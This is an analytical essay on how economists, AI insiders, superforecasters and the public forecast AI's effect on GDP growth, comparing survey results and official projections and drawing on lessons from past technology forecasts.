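Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham found that most economists expected AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year from 2025 to 2035, while most people in the AI industry expected 3 to 30.

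If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would make it 1% larger after ten years than it would have been without them. An extra 1.5 points would make it 16% larger, an extra 3 points about a third larger, and an extra 30 points thirteen times as large.

The division isn't perfect. Goldman Sachs economists forecast an extra 1.5 percentage points in March 2023, but two months later the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek forecast 2.8.

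### A disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", and that most economists would also predict very fast growth if they expected AI to become as capable as the insiders do. Korinek's work fits this view. In a model Korinek published in 2024, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all human work, over six times the boost in the 2023 forecast.

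One way to test Cunningham's view is to tell economists how capable AI will be and ask them what will happen to GDP. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

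Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer-service agents and paralegals. It also finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people. The table shows the median forecasts of US GDP growth, in % a year.

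| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Even when economists assumed rapid AI progress, they forecast far less growth than most insiders in Cunningham's collection expect. They thought such progress would roughly double labour productivity growth, to 4% a year by the late 2040s. They expected GDP to grow more slowly than productivity because the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%.

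A later panel gave a similar answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%.

Karger and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–29. More than 80% came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI ability accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which level AI would reach for only 0.3%. They conclude that Cunningham is wrong.

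The 0.3% is low because the economists thought AI's abilities would matter little for growth, at least before 2030, so disagreement about those abilities had little effect on their forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same gap would change the forecast by almost 4 points.

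The method also understates disagreement about AI's abilities, because Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, the two on which economists' probabilities differed most. They also acknowledge that two people could imagine quite different AI systems under the same label.

The AI experts and economists gave moderate or rapid progress almost the same chance (62% and 61%), but the AI experts forecast faster growth in the 2040s. Their disagreement is therefore about economics rather than the pace of AI progress. The gap in their overall forecasts is only half a percentage point, however, and the sample may be missing people who predict growth of 10% or more, since only 27 of the experts worked in the AI industry.

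Surveys that Anthropic published in October give Cunningham better support. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. However, the question was about unemployment, which can rise without GDP growing quickly, and few American adults are economists.

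Beliefs about AI's abilities probably explain part of the gap but can't explain all of it. Anyone who expects growth of 30% must either disagree with these economists about how the economy works or expect AI to go far beyond the rapid scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a group of "economic skeptics" who may accept that very capable AI is coming soon but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

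### Forecasts of ability in 2026

Many well-known AI forecasts do not cover GDP. In April and May 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

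Those dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, experts would see an even chance of reaching it by the late 2050s. Their range is also wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on the same assumption that it arrives before 2100.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look cautious. Experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

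The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He moved up this forecast of AI's abilities largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

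Ege Erdil, a co-author of the paper on explosive growth, was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The date for full automation is closer to an economic forecast, because full automation requires firms to use AI as well as laboratories to build it. If Patel and Erdil are both right, AI could exceed the best experts ten years before it replaces most workers.

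Forecasts of AI's abilities also change direction often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people at most intellectual work, will arrive. In 2025, forecasters generally moved their dates later. Everyone in the collection who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

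### Official projections and near-term forecasts

Official US projections show no sign of an AI boom. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine other forecasts for 2025–29, most of them from 2025. Eight, including those of the Federal Reserve and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), put growth between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. The White House budget office projected 2.8%, assuming that the president's policies take effect. The two projections available for 2045–49 were 1.3% and 1.6%. The CBO expects TFP to grow by about 0.8% a year in 2025–29 and 1.1% in the late 2040s, while the surveyed economists expect 1.2% and 1.5%.

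Forecasts for the next year or two depend more on building AI than on using it. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing Bloomberg, reports that large banks expect US growth to slow from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, mainly because AI investment will grow more slowly. In a December survey described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists expected growth to continue and most often predicted the next recession for 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

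Longer-term forecasts are often vague about the size of the effect. In October, 54% of 94 economists told the Financial Times that many or almost all G20 economies would gain significantly from AI over the next decade, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. A forecaster could have agreed with that whether they expected half a percentage point of extra growth or ten.

Anthropic's economic model gives much larger numbers. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports co-founder Jack Clark's remarks on AI's potential boost to US GDP. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) explains that the highest figure, $44.4 trillion in 2030, comes from an extreme scenario that assumes rapid AI advances and adoption. The modest scenario gives $34.1 trillion. If the two diverge in 2026, the extreme one requires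 annual growth about seven percentage points higher. That scenario isn't the company's central forecast.

One public bet is on whether US GDP per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20%. The economists' survey does not support odds that high, since the median economist put only a 10% chance on growth above 7% in the late 2040s, even assuming rapid AI progress. But the terms of one bet are weak evidence of what anyone other than the bettors believes.

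### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have badly misjudged nuclear power, solar power and computing, and the errors ran in both directions.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s: US nuclear capacity in 2000 | Around 1,000 gigawatts | About 98 gigawatts |
| International Energy Agency, 2009: world solar capacity in 2030 | 244 gigawatts | Passed in 2016 |
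| CBO, early 1997: US GDP growth over the next decade | About 2% a year | More than 3% a year |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2004: US productivity growth over the next decade | 2.6% a year | About 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022 |

The nuclear forecast was too high by a factor of ten. The commission expected electricity demand to keep doubling about every decade, as it had since the Second World War. Demand growth slowed sharply after 1973, construction costs rose, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors. Fusion developers have also usually been too optimistic, predicting opening dates that were too early.

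The solar projection was too low. By 2025 the world's solar panels produced more power on average, counting nights and cloudy days, than the agency had projected they would produce in full sunshine in 2030. The agency's scenarios start from assumptions about government policy, so they aren't strictly predictions. Still, for years they showed annual installations levelling off while actual installations kept rising.

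A forecaster who learned from nuclear power to distrust exponential growth would have been wrong about solar. In hindsight, mass production explains why their growth differed. A forecaster in 2009 could have given that reason to expect solar to keep growing, but could also have argued that its growth would slow when subsidies ran out.

Forecasters were too pessimistic about computing before the boom and too optimistic near its end. The CBO made its 1997 projection after two decades of weak productivity growth. *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?*, by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh, followed almost a decade of rapid growth. Both forecasts largely extended recent experience and did not foresee the change in productivity growth. A year after the second forecast, Jovanovic and Rousseau predicted a long computer-led boom and also missed the slowdown.

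These are famous failures, so they can't show how large a typical error is. Both computing-era forecasts were wrong by about one percentage point a year over a decade or more. Most of the economists in Cunningham's collection expect AI to add about that much or less, so even if they are right, errors in forecasting the rest of growth could hide AI's contribution. An extra 10 points a year would be obvious despite errors of this size.

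Superforecasters have the best documented records of anyone in these surveys, but they earned them in tournaments made up mostly of geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting growth 25 years ahead.

### What forecasts take from history

Economists' forecasts of growth from AI are partly based on how long earlier technologies took to affect the economy. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) adds that they cited the decades it took for the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Treating the lags and these forecasts as separate evidence against rapid growth would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

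The survey may have strengthened this effect, because Karger and colleagues displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions. They acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to those rates. The median economist's forecast for 2025–29 was only 0.1 percentage points above the average of the previous five years. Similarly, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of each group in another of the institute's surveys expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. That is usually a safe prediction over four years, whatever the technology.

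Insiders base their forecasts on the recent growth of AI's abilities, a much shorter history than that of steam or electricity. They can use information that no study of those technologies could contain, such as how fast AI is taking over research tasks. But they have to assume how AI's abilities will turn into economic output, and there is little evidence so far to check that assumption against.

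The conditional forecasts are the most useful, because later data can contradict them. If AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030, the median economist gives an 80% chance that average growth in 2025–29 will fall between 1.2% and 5.5%. Growth above that range would suggest that economists had underestimated capable AI's effect on the economy. If AI reached the rapid scenario but growth stayed near 2%, the insiders would have been right about the technology but wrong, at least by then, about GDP.
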